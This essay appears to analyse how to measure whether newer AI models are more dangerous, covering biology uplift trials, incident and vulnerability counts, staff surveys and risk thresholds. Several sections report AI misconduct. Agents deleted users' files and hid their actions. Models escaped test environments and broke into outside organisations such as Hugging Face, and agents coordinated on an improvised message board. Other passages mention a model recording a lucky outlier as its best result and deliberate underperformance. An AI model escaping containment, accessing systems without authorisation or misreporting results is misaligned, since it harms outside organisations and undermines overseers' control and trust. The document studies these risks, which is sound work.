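Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's chemistry and biology scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. Readers could see that it had improved, but not whether it had become good enough to worry about. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the same results with experts' scores. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others.

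One of those comparisons, on the Virology Capabilities Test, gave the experts a harder format than Gemini. The test's questions are about fixing problems in laboratory work. The experts had to identify every correct answer to each question, while Gemini only had to choose one. The easier format can also hide differences between models. OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% in the easier format, but in the harder one o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

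On this virology test, Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.574, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.483, and the experts averaged 0.221. The models probably faced the same format as the experts, because Reed and colleagues list the version in Anthropic's report on the earlier Claude Opus 4 as the harder one, and Anthropic didn't modify the test for Mythos Preview.

Anthropic considers a score notable if it reaches the expert average. Opus 4.6 scored 2.2 times that average and Mythos Preview 2.6 times, so both far exceed the threshold and it doesn't distinguish them. Dividing the second ratio by the first cancels out the experts' score and gives 0.574/0.483, or about 1.2, which is an ordinary comparison of two models on one test. It doesn't show whether moving from 2.2 to 2.6 times the expert average makes a model any more useful to someone planning an attack.

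Teams of top virologists provide a higher human benchmark. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, they perform about as well on this test as models that score 55% to 61%. Mythos Preview is roughly level with those teams, and Opus 4.6 is behind them.

A full range of human scores is even more useful. Since 2018, Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, has given 57 specialists an unpublished task in predicting and designing biological sequences. Mythos Preview's average over eight attempts was in the top quarter of human scores on both prediction and design, and above the 90th percentile for prediction, but it did not beat the best person on either. Opus 4.6 did moderately worse, and Opus 4.5 notably worse. A stronger model could still place higher against the human scores, although only about six people scored above the 90th percentile and the highest score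 is one person's result. The specialists also spent at most two to three hours on the task, so the results are weak evidence about longer projects.

### What people can get out of a model

A model may have knowledge that its user can't get from it. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, but the models often did better alone than with novices. On the virology test, novices with models scored 28%, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% alone. The novices used older models, which may explain some of that difference.

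Anthropic's own uplift trial asked biologists with PhDs to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each procedure for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the experiment:

| Who wrote the procedure | Number | Average critical failures | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 | 4 |
| People with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 | 3 |
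| People with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 | 3 |
| Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 | not reported |

People did better on average with Mythos Preview than with Opus 4.6, but nobody wrote a complete procedure, and the best one from each group had two critical failures. The model did about as well alone as with a biologist. People also did worse with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5. This may not mean Opus 4.6 was less helpful, because the groups were small and the people with Opus 4.5 could spread their 16 hours of work over an extra day.

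### Novices in a real laboratory

Writing a procedure is easier to study than carrying one out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of laboratory work, the one with 153 participants mentioned in the first section. The researchers gave novices 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025 to complete five tasks that model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The participants received safety training but no instruction in the procedures. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use leading models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models had no safety filters, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

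Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have seriously hindered people or more than doubled their success rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

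The rest of the data suggests a modest benefit. The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. In an analysis they designed after seeing the results, the researchers pooled all the tasks in a Bayesian model. It estimated that AI help multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (The two upper limits are the same by coincidence.)

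That upper limit is useful evidence about mid-2025 models. Vaccaro and colleagues give an uplift ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect a safety trial should be able to detect, and 5 is well outside the interval. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. This is a judgement, but it illustrates that risk in the world need not rise at the same rate as uplift in a laboratory.

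The trial is much weaker evidence about later models, because the novices were held back partly by bad advice and not only by a lack of hands-on skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reported from the participants' transcripts that the models had frequently been wrong. A 2026 model recommended the right materials and method where a mid-2025 model had recommended the wrong ones. Newer models have therefore removed some of the bad advice that held the novices back.

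But better advice may not make novices more successful in the laboratory. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and people who used the models more heavily were not significantly more successful at growing cells. There appears to be no published laboratory trial of similar size with 2026 models. Until there is one, researchers can't conclude from the 2025 result that newer models are safe in a novice's hands, or tell from the models' better advice how much more dangerous they are.

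### Comparing one trial with another

Suppose somebody repeats the trial with a newer model. Dividing the new uplift ratio by the old one compares the two models, provided the control groups would have performed equally well:

U(new) / U(old) = (people with new model / new control group) / (people with old model / old control group)

Comparing two models' U values works if the control groups succeed at the same rate, because those rates cancel, but it can give a badly wrong answer if they don't. In an invented example, 10% of novices succeed without AI and 15% with an older model, so U is 1.5. A later trial recruits biology graduates, of whom 30% succeed without AI and 36% with a newer model, so U is 1.2. The newer model may well be better, with a lower U because the graduates needed less help.

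The tasks, the internet tools and the training also have to match between trials. Hong and colleagues gave everyone a four-hour course in using models, yet 40% of the group with models never uploaded an image for a model to examine. If a later trial taught people to upload images, some of the improvement would come from the course.

Even a perfect repeat of the trial might not detect an improvement. On a logarithmic scale, the interval from 0.74 to 2.62 corresponds to a standard error of about 0.32. If the second trial were equally precise, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.32² + 0.32²) ≈ 0.45. The newer model would then need about 2.4 times the older one's uplift, or a ratio of about 3.5, for the difference to be clearly more than chance. A trial in which more people succeeded would be more precise.

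Small trials can also mislead when success is rare. If nobody in the control group succeeds, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the model has given people an entirely new ability. But if the success rate were 6.6%, as in Hong's control group, a control group of ten would have no successes about half the time, so an infinite U from such a trial could easily be luck.

It is better to test both generations in the same trial, with one control group. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial, wrote for METR (2026) that it cost $1.9 million, but that most such costs are fixed, so adding another model is straightforward once the participants are there. Time is the bigger constraint, since the trial took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Righetti proposes running a trial about every six months to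 check whether the faster tests used in between are still a good guide.

### Predicting uplift from test scores

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a way to fill the gaps between trials. Developers would use past trials to estimate how uplift depends on benchmark scores, then predict it for a new model from its scores alone:

U = β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Each BM is the model's score on one benchmark, and each β is the change in uplift per point on that benchmark. The equation also needs a constant term, because without one a model that scored zero on everything would have a predicted uplift of 0, when a useless model should have an uplift of about 1. Developers would run human trials only for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift exceeds a set limit.

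There is little data to fit this equation. Most of the usable ratios that Vaccaro and colleagues collected come from three Anthropic trials:

| Trial | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning to acquire a bioweapon, first trial | 2.1 | – | – | – |
| Planning to acquire a bioweapon, later trial | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.5 | – |
| Reconstructing a virus | 1.32 | – | 1.82 | 1.97 |

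Within each of the last two rows, the models one would expect to be more capable gave more help, which is encouraging for the proposal. But Sonnet 3.7 has three different uplift ratios, two of them for the same kind of task. The equation can produce only one prediction from that model's benchmark scores, so it would have to treat the differences between trials as noise. Fitting each task separately leaves at most three models. An equation with a constant and two benchmarks would fit three models perfectly, whatever the numbers were, leaving no data to test it.

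Anthropic's later trial is hard to reconcile with the method. Opus 4.6 beat Opus 4.5 on the sequence task, so that test would predict better procedures from people using Opus 4.6. Instead, they had more critical failures. The extra day or chance may explain this, but a regression fitted to so few trials can't correct for differences in trial conditions.

The prediction is also least reliable for new leading models, the ones people most want to know about, because they usually score above every model in the earlier trials. Suppose three models scored 30%, 40% and 50% on a benchmark and had uplift ratios of 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8. A straight line predicts a ratio of 2.7 for a new model that scores 80%. A line fitted to the logarithms of the ratios matches the three models almost as well and predicts 3.3. If each trial were as imprecise as Hong's, the 95% interval around 3.3 would run from about 0.5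 to 20. The true ratio might also stop rising once hands-on skill became the main obstacle.

A benchmark also stops being useful for comparing models once they all score near the maximum. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview omits the chemical and biological tests that Opus 4.5 had already saturated. An equation based on those tests would predict almost the same uplift for every later model.

### Control groups that use AI

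Uplift depends on what people in the control group can use, and ordinary tools now include AI. Hong and colleagues had to block AI websites and the AI summaries in search results. Four of the 76 people in the control group still reported using AI occasionally, but excluding them didn't change the conclusions. Anthropic measures biological uplift against the tools available in 2023, which keeps the baseline fixed but makes it less and less like what people use.

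Suppose 5% of people succeed at a task without AI, 10% with last year's model and 12% with this year's. This year's model has an uplift ratio of 2.4 over no AI and 1.2 over last year's model. The 2.4 helps show how much danger AI has added in total, and the 1.2 helps show how much the new release adds for someone who already has the old one.

Mixing the two baselines can reverse the apparent trend. In a hypothetical example, 10% of people using last year's model succeeded, compared with 5% of a control group without AI, a ratio of 2. This year, 12% of people using the newest model succeed, compared with 10% of a control group allowed to use ordinary tools, including last year's model, a ratio of 1.2. Someone who compared only the ratios would conclude that AI had become less dangerous, even though the success rate of people using the newest model had risen.

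## What incident and vulnerability counts can show

Counts of AI incidents and software flaws depend partly on how much people use a model and how hard they look for problems. Nobody controls these factors the way an evaluator controls the conditions of a test.

### From a count to a rate

One identity separates these influences:

reported events = amount of use × events per use × share detected and reported

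A claim that a newer model is more dangerous concerns the middle term. To find how that term changed between two periods, divide:

change in rate = change in reports / (change in use × change in share reported)

Suppose reports of AI agents deleting people's files rise fivefold in a year. If people use agents three times as much and are 1.6 times as likely to notice and report a deletion, the rate per use has changed by a factor of 5/(3 × 1.6), or 1.04. It has hardly moved. Other assumptions turn the same fivefold rise into a large deterioration or an improvement:

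| Growth in use | Growth in share reported | Rate per use |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.25 times | Doubles |
| 3 times | 1.6 times | Almost unchanged |
| 4 times | 2 times | Falls by more than a third |

Even a real rise in the incident rate may have a cause other than the model. People who come to trust agents give them more permissions, which can lead to more incidents, such as deleted production databases.

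### Misbehaviour reported on X

For *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London searched the social network X for evidence of AI systems acting against their users' wishes or hiding what they had done. They collected 3.4 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that contained an image or a link to a conversation. A cheap language model discarded most of them. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence, and 895 scored at least 5. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents. One case, in which an agent deleted a user's emails, was described in 112 posts.

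Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, which is 4.9 times as many. If the incidents are independent, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio is about 3.8 to 6.4, so the rise in the count is too large to be explained by chance.

The number of posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7 times. If that figure measures the growth in reporting, greater use of agents, more misbehaviour per use, or both would account for the remaining 2.9-fold rise. If people's use of agents had roughly tripled in those five months, the rate of misbehaviour per use would be unchanged. Shaffer Shane and colleagues have no figures for use, and they acknowledge that their method can't reliably track changes in models' propensities. It is plausible that use grew rapidly, because the open-source agent software OpenClaw and several models better suited to working as agents came out during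 the study. But those releases also changed which models people were using, so worse behaviour by the newer ones could explain part of the rise too.

The 1.7 is also an imperfect measure of reporting. More misbehaviour would produce more posts, so dividing by 1.7 may remove part of a real increase. But it doesn't account for people posting better evidence, which could matter a lot because 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5, the minimum for inclusion. The same AI behaviour might have scored 4 in October with an incomplete screenshot and 5 in March with a fuller one.

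Later counts don't show a steady climb. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the centre's Loss of Control Observatory found over 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly double June's total. July's total was close to the 319 of February and March, so if the method stayed the same, the monthly count fell by roughly half and then recovered while developers kept releasing stronger models. The break-in at Hugging Face also became public in July, which may have made users more alert. According to Eastern Eye (2026), software developers posted most of the year's cases, so the count is weak evidence about people who use AI for other work.

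### What incident databases count

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that relies heavily on news reports, added 148 entries from May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). That is 47% more than the 101 that the entry numbers in Atherton (2025) imply for August to October 2025. These figures count entries by when editors logged them, and some of the events had come to light late or had waited to be processed. The database also contained only a small fraction of the incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found on X.

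Another problem with the OECD's incident monitor is that one entry can cover one event or hundreds. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) is a single entry for the whole X study, which includes nearly 700 cases. Entry dates can also mislead. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is dated 1 September but describes events between April and July. A chart of entries per month would therefore mostly track news coverage.

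METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards: 13 involve Claude Mythos Preview, seven Claude Opus 4.7 and one Claude Opus 4.6. This doesn't mean that Mythos Preview misbehaved 13 times as often as Opus 4.6, because METR included the cases that companies had described in enough detail, and the count therefore depends on how much Anthropic found and chose to write about each model. Another 18 cases come from METR's own tests, where staff picked the most interesting from a larger set that included more than 100 solutions obtained by cheating. METR also can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose. A developer that investigates thoroughly and publishes the results will look worse in such a catalogue than one that does neither.

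### Software flaws found after Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing so they could secure their software. Epoch AI counted the publicly recorded vulnerabilities rated High or Critical at 21 organisations. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

The same identity applies, with searching in place of use:

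flaws recorded = search effort × flaws found per unit of effort × share publicly recorded

A better model raises the yield of each search. But Project Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and OpenAI's Daybreak programme paid for more searching. If the organisations searched 3.6 times as hard in May as they had in 2025, the yield of each search didn't change. The model and the money arrived together, so the timing can't be used to tell the two explanations apart. Organisations also record a flaw publicly some time after finding it, so part of April's rise may come from earlier searches, and some of what Mythos Preview found in May would not yet be in the count.

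Separating the explanations would first require records of the credits and staff time each organisation used on searches each month, the date of each discovery and the tool that made it. Similar organisations that received equal credits for an older model would make a good control group. Better still, two models could search identical copies of unrepaired code on the same budget. In an invented example, the older model finds 60 serious flaws and the newer one finds 90, with 50 found by both. The newer model therefore finds 1.5 times as many flaws, including 40 that the older one missed. If nobody had run the older model, all 90 would have looked like the newer model's contribution.

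Models being compared need to search identical copies of a program, because otherwise the model that searches second has less left to find. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had reportedly already scanned. This could mean that the older tools were just as good, or that there was little left for any tool to find.

The closest thing Epoch AI identified to a matched test of discovery is an internal Anthropic benchmark in which a model must find a flaw and trigger a crash. Mythos Preview succeeded in 76.7% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 61.5%. This supports the claim that Mythos Preview is better at finding flaws. It doesn't show how much of the 3.6-fold rise is due to that, because the benchmark measures how often a model produces a crash, while the organisations were counting separate flaws across large bodies of code.

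The number of recorded vulnerabilities can rise without an increase in harm. Defenders found these flaws so they could repair them, and each repair leaves attackers with one fewer to use. The count is a warning about what attackers could do with a similar model, especially against software that nobody has searched.

### Agents that broke into outside systems

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during tests. The models that entered Hugging Face's systems were mainly copies of an unreleased research model, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) then reported that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning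 signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta also disclosed a break-in by one of its models.

*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) asks whether the leading developers have crossed a shared threshold of capability. OpenAI's case is some evidence that they have, because its models got out of a restricted environment by exploiting previously unknown flaws. Anthropic's cases are much weaker evidence. Its models had internet access only because of a misunderstanding between the company and its testing partner, and they then used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. An older model might have done the same with that access, and no model could have done it from a properly sealed environment.

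The tasks had also changed. OpenAI's models were attempting ExploitGym, an exploit-writing test published in May 2026, and the agents that drove the incident used an exceptionally large amount of reasoning. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they improvised during the incident. An older model that took only easier tests, or that stopped sooner, would have had less reason to look for answers elsewhere.

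CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's finding that models' propensity to compromise infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold when they run with the scaffold and instructions of the public ChatGPT. An effect that large could easily hide a difference between two generations of models, or be mistaken for one. GPT-5.6 Sol had a smaller role in the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI's summary doesn't give the number of agents that were Sol, so readers can't calculate whether Sol was less likely to take part.

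Companies also began searching their logs much harder in July, which partly explains why the disclosures came so close together. OpenAI's agents first used the message board on 12 May, and an internal team noticed some of the activity later that month. The people who handled an outage in July didn't understand its significance, and OpenAI connected the events only on 20 July. Anthropic began its own search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI went public, and by the next day had found all three incidents, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, so without the search its count might have stayed at zero.

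Anthropic reports how many test runs it reviewed as well as how many incidents it found, which is unusual. Of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, six led to a break-in, or about four per 100,000. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 141,006 runs involved each model. Four of the six break-ins involved Opus 4.7, but all four came from one exercise, in which the fictional target happened to share its name with a real website.

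A clean record for an older model wouldn't mean much either. If an older model had made 10,000 of those runs with the same underlying rate of break-ins as the rest, it would have had about a 65% chance of causing none, assuming the runs were independent. Older Claude models probably also had fewer opportunities to cause one. Anthropic started its cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025 with 40 puzzles and has added tests since.

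If anything, the three incidents suggest that newer models behave better. Opus 4.7, the oldest, carried on after recognising that its target was real. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but convinced itself that it was not. The newest, an internal research model, stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic warns that this was not a controlled comparison, and each model was in a different scenario.

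### Usage figures and audits of old logs

Developers could supply much of the information missing from these counts. They know how many tasks each model has carried out, how long the tasks lasted and often what permissions the model had. CSIS recommends that government agencies buying frontier systems require incident reporting and audit logs, which would give outsiders some of the same information.

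Which system looks more dangerous can depend on whether incidents are counted per task or per hour of work. Suppose an older agent works for ten minutes per task and causes one incident in 10,000 tasks, while a newer one works for an hour per task and causes three incidents in the same number of tasks. The newer agent causes three times as many incidents per task but half as many per hour. The rate per task is more useful for deciding whether to give an agent a particular job, while the rate per hour is a fairer measure of the model's propensity to cause incidents.

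Usage figures don't correct for differences in detection. To do that, an auditor could use the same monitoring software to search random samples of both generations' logs, limited to tasks with similar permissions. Adding known incidents to each sample would show what share the software catches. OpenAI did part of this within a single training run that contributed to the research model. Its improved monitor found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common as training went on, as did serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents. Because these rates come from one monitor, they are better evidence of a change in propensity than the number of break-ins is. Searching older models' logs the same way would extend the comparison across generations, if the developer had kept those logs.

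Such an audit could still miss an increase in the rarest events. An auditor would need about 600,000 runs from each model, more than four times as many as Anthropic reviewed in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from four break-ins per 100,000 runs to eight. Milder misconduct, such as ignoring an instruction to stop, is more common, so an auditor would need far fewer runs to detect a rise in it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare it to the near misses that aviation authorities record, which can reveal a growing risk before there is a crash.

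## Staff judgement, risk thresholds and the burden of proof

Anthropic used to rule out dangerous research skills by showing that its models failed certain tasks. This worked because a model that can't do an essential part of a researcher's job can't replace the researcher. But a model that passes may still lack other skills the job needs, so tests that models now pass can't show whether they have the dangerous skills.

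The designer of one internal set of research tasks judged that a model scoring below 0.6 could not match an entry-level researcher. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.604, Opus 4.6 about 0.61 and Claude Mythos Preview 0.65. Anthropic didn't believe that either of the two later models could do an entry-level researcher's job, but it could no longer use this test to support that view, so it asked its staff instead.

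### Two surveys that look comparable

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) summarises the survey of 16 staff about Opus 4.6 mentioned in the first section. The main question was whether better scaffolding and tools had a more than 50% chance of turning the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed this. Staff also compared generations, and none rated the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 as larger than the previous one, from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5. Their estimates of how much the model raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

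Two months later, Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought it was already a replacement for an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of work on its scaffold.

The change from none of 16 people to four or five of 18 may not reflect a sharp rise in concern, because Anthropic handled the two sets of answers differently. In the first survey, five of the 16 people initially chose something other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not follow up on the Mythos Preview answers in this way, although it suspected that doing so would have lowered the numbers.

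| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 16 | 18 |
| First answers that gave the model a substantial chance | 5 (31%) | 4 or 5 (22% or 28%) |
| After follow-up | None, as Anthropic reported it | No follow-up |

(The Mythos Preview figure depends on whether the person who saw a replacement already is one of the four.)

The first answers show no rise, and they are the ones to compare because a difference in follow-up conversations is a difference in test conditions. They can't rule out a rise either, because the samples are so small that the 95% interval for a change from 31% to 28% runs from about −34 to +27 percentage points. The surveys therefore don't show whether Mythos Preview was closer than Opus 4.6 to replacing a researcher, even though it did better on the research tasks.

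It would have been better to ask the same people about both models, in the same survey and with the same wording. Differences in how optimistic people are about AI would then largely cancel out.

### METR's review

The main criticism in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concerned the answers that staff could choose from. The lowest option on the crucial question was "unlikely", which Anthropic defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people would all have picked it whether they each thought the chance was 40% or 0.1%, but only the 0.1% estimates would support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was very low. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

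METR also thought the wording might encourage reassuring answers. The survey's title referred to ASL-4, a stricter level of precautions, and staff read in the introduction that their answers would help to rule that level in or out. The table with the crucial question was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". The follow-up conversations could have added to the bias, because Anthropic questioned only the five people whose answers implied a higher risk and so could not find mistakes in the other 11 answers. METR saw summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone.

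A more basic objection is that AI could be dangerous without replacing researchers completely. If AI did all the programming, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction, progress could speed up enormously. Anthropic answered a version of this objection in its system card for Mythos Preview, saying it expects a dramatic acceleration to require either a model that could replace many senior researchers or extreme specialised skills that staff would readily notice.

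Anthropic also argues that doubling each person's productivity would not double the pace of progress, because extra research effort brings diminishing returns. If progress grew with the square root of effort, for example, doubling productivity would speed up progress by only 41%. So the median estimate of 100% in the first survey doesn't imply that research at Anthropic was moving twice as fast. But how quickly returns diminish is also a matter of judgement, and METR doubts that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their own work.

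Despite these objections, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It was persuaded by its own tests of the model and by the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field of research. The second kind of evidence could only accumulate after the release, so although Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, the company had to decide without some of the best evidence for it.

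Anthropic's response to METR's review is known mainly from the corrections METR expected it to make. The claim that none of the 16 people surveyed believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold was inaccurate, because one of them had never directly answered the crucial question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and to state that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the scaffold. METR removed both points from an updated version of its review but kept its criticisms of the survey's design. Anthropic had the power to veto publication of the review, and METR hopes to limit that power to redactions in future.

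### From a survey to one person's judgement

For Mythos Preview, the survey was only supporting evidence. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its risk policy, made the final judgement, drawing on conversations with employees and observation of their work. Anthropic acknowledged that the basis for this judgement was difficult to make clear to outsiders, and that the company was less confident in the conclusion than it had been for any previous model.

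Anthropic published some examples of Mythos Preview's mistakes. In one, the model had been speeding up a program, then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to get a lucky measurement, and recorded an outlier as a new best result. These examples are good evidence that the model lacked some of a researcher's judgement, but they can't show whether it had more judgement than Opus 4.6, because Anthropic didn't report how often either model made such mistakes.

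By August 2026, Anthropic had a harder test, CoBench, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A model has to find the root causes of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and Model 2, an unreleased internal model, scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

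CoBench gives outsiders a number they can follow over time, but Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve, which lowers that model's score more than other models' scores. Suppose an older model solves 70 of 100 problems and a newer one solves 80. The testers then remove 50 problems that the older model reliably solves, 48 of which the newer one also solves. The older model now scores 20 out of 50 (40%) and the newer one 32 out of 50 (64%). Removing those problems has widened the gap from 10 points to 24 without any change in either model.

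Model 2's eight-point lead over Mythos Preview is therefore probably inflated. Its 12.5-point lead over Mythos 5 is a fairer comparison, since Anthropic didn't use Model 2 or Mythos 5 to choose the problems.

### Three claims about danger

Judgements like these often end in one of three claims, which need different evidence. Let N be the new model's dangerous capability, O the old model's and T a threshold fixed in advance:

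more dangerous than the last model: N > O

past the threshold: N ≥ T

cannot rule out that it is past the threshold: P(N ≥ T) > ε

Here ε is the largest probability the developer will tolerate of the model being past the threshold. The first claim requires a baseline from the old model, but the other two do not. The first claim can be true without the second, as with Mythos Preview. Anthropic judged that its risk of misaligned behaviour was higher than for earlier models but still very low.

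The third claim is partly about the evidence. In an invented example, the threshold is 100 and the developer tolerates a 5% chance that a model is past it. One model's estimated score is 80 on good tests, with a standard error of 5, so the developer can safely rule out that it is past the threshold. Another model's estimated score is 75 on nearly saturated tests, with a standard error of 20. The second model is probably less capable, but it has about an 11% chance of being past the threshold, assuming the errors follow a normal distribution, so the developer can't rule that out.

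Anthropic made a claim of the third kind in 2025, when it was no longer comfortable ruling out that Claude Opus 4 needed a stricter set of protections called ASL-3, though it felt able to rule this out for Claude Sonnet 4. In the later of its two bioweapon-planning trials, the group without AI scored 25%, people with Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13% and people with Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11%. Anthropic's threshold for this trial was 2.8 times the score of the group without AI, or 70%. The Opus 4 group scored below the threshold, but the top of its range was 76%, compared with 53% for the Sonnet 4 group.

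So it would have been equally wrong to report that Opus 4 had passed the threshold in this trial or that it was safely below it.

Claims about a threshold also stop being comparable if the developer rewrites it. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had changed its definitions by August 2026. Its threshold for new kinds of biological weapon now covers only whether AI can substitute for scarce human expertise, not other ways a model might help. He accepts that developers should sometimes relax a rule when they have good evidence, but wants a much higher standard for doing so, especially when a model is about to cross the threshold.

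Labels such as "very low" are even less precise. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz points out that the labels have no strict definitions, and he would have been inclined to choose "medium". Readers can tell from the change that Anthropic had become more worried, but not how much more, or how much of the new concern was about newer models.

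### Relying on an earlier model's assessment

Developers can avoid much of this uncertainty when a new model is no more capable than one they have already assessed (the reference model), because they don't need to know exactly how dangerous either model is. The industry group Frontier Model Forum calls this a relative capability assessment, and its *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes two ways to make the argument. The developer can show that the new model is less capable than one that was safe enough without safeguards, or that it is about as capable as one that safeguards made safe and that it has similar safeguards. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a related test for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

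Anthropic used part of this reasoning for Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026. It described the model as more capable than earlier Sonnet models but not an advance on its stronger Opus and Mythos models. It judged the model's alignment risk to be very low, but higher than that of previous Sonnet models.

The relative argument needs stronger evidence than a finding that two scores don't differ significantly. Suppose the reference model scores 60% on a test of 100 questions and the new model scores 62%. If the results are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −12 to +16 points, so the new model could still be much more capable. With the same scores on 2,000 questions, the upper end falls to about 5 points. The developer has to decide beforehand how large an increase would be acceptable and show that the upper end of the interval is below it.

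Poor elicitation of the old model makes the new one look more dangerous than it is, whereas poor elicitation of the new model lets it wrongly inherit the old one's clearance. For example, anyone who took Claude Opus 4.7's low ExploitGym score at face value would have cleared the model largely because it gave up early. The Forum therefore advises developers to check whether a low score comes from lack of ability, refusals or deliberate underperformance.

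A model can also gain a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, while scoring lower than the reference model on existing tests. The Forum recommends that experts consider whether the ability creates a new way to cause harm. The Forum considers a score slightly higher than the reference model's acceptable without deeper testing when both models are far from any threshold, but not when they are close to one.

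Small increases can add up if each model becomes the reference for the next. If the first model scores 50 and each successor scores three points higher than the last, the 14th successor will pass a threshold of 90. Comparing every model with the last one that had a full assessment prevents this.

The second form of the argument also depends on the old safeguards having worked. In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with filters meant to block help with making biological weapons. Until April 2026, these filters did not run on traffic through the platforms Anthropic used to collect human feedback, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people had access through those platforms, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. A new model with "the same safeguards" would also have run without the filters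 there.

Mowshowitz reports that in August, Anthropic revised its February rating of one risk from "very low" to "low". The change is in the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, so the missing filters are a likely reason. Someone who compares a later rating with the original one could therefore mistake the correction for an increase in danger.

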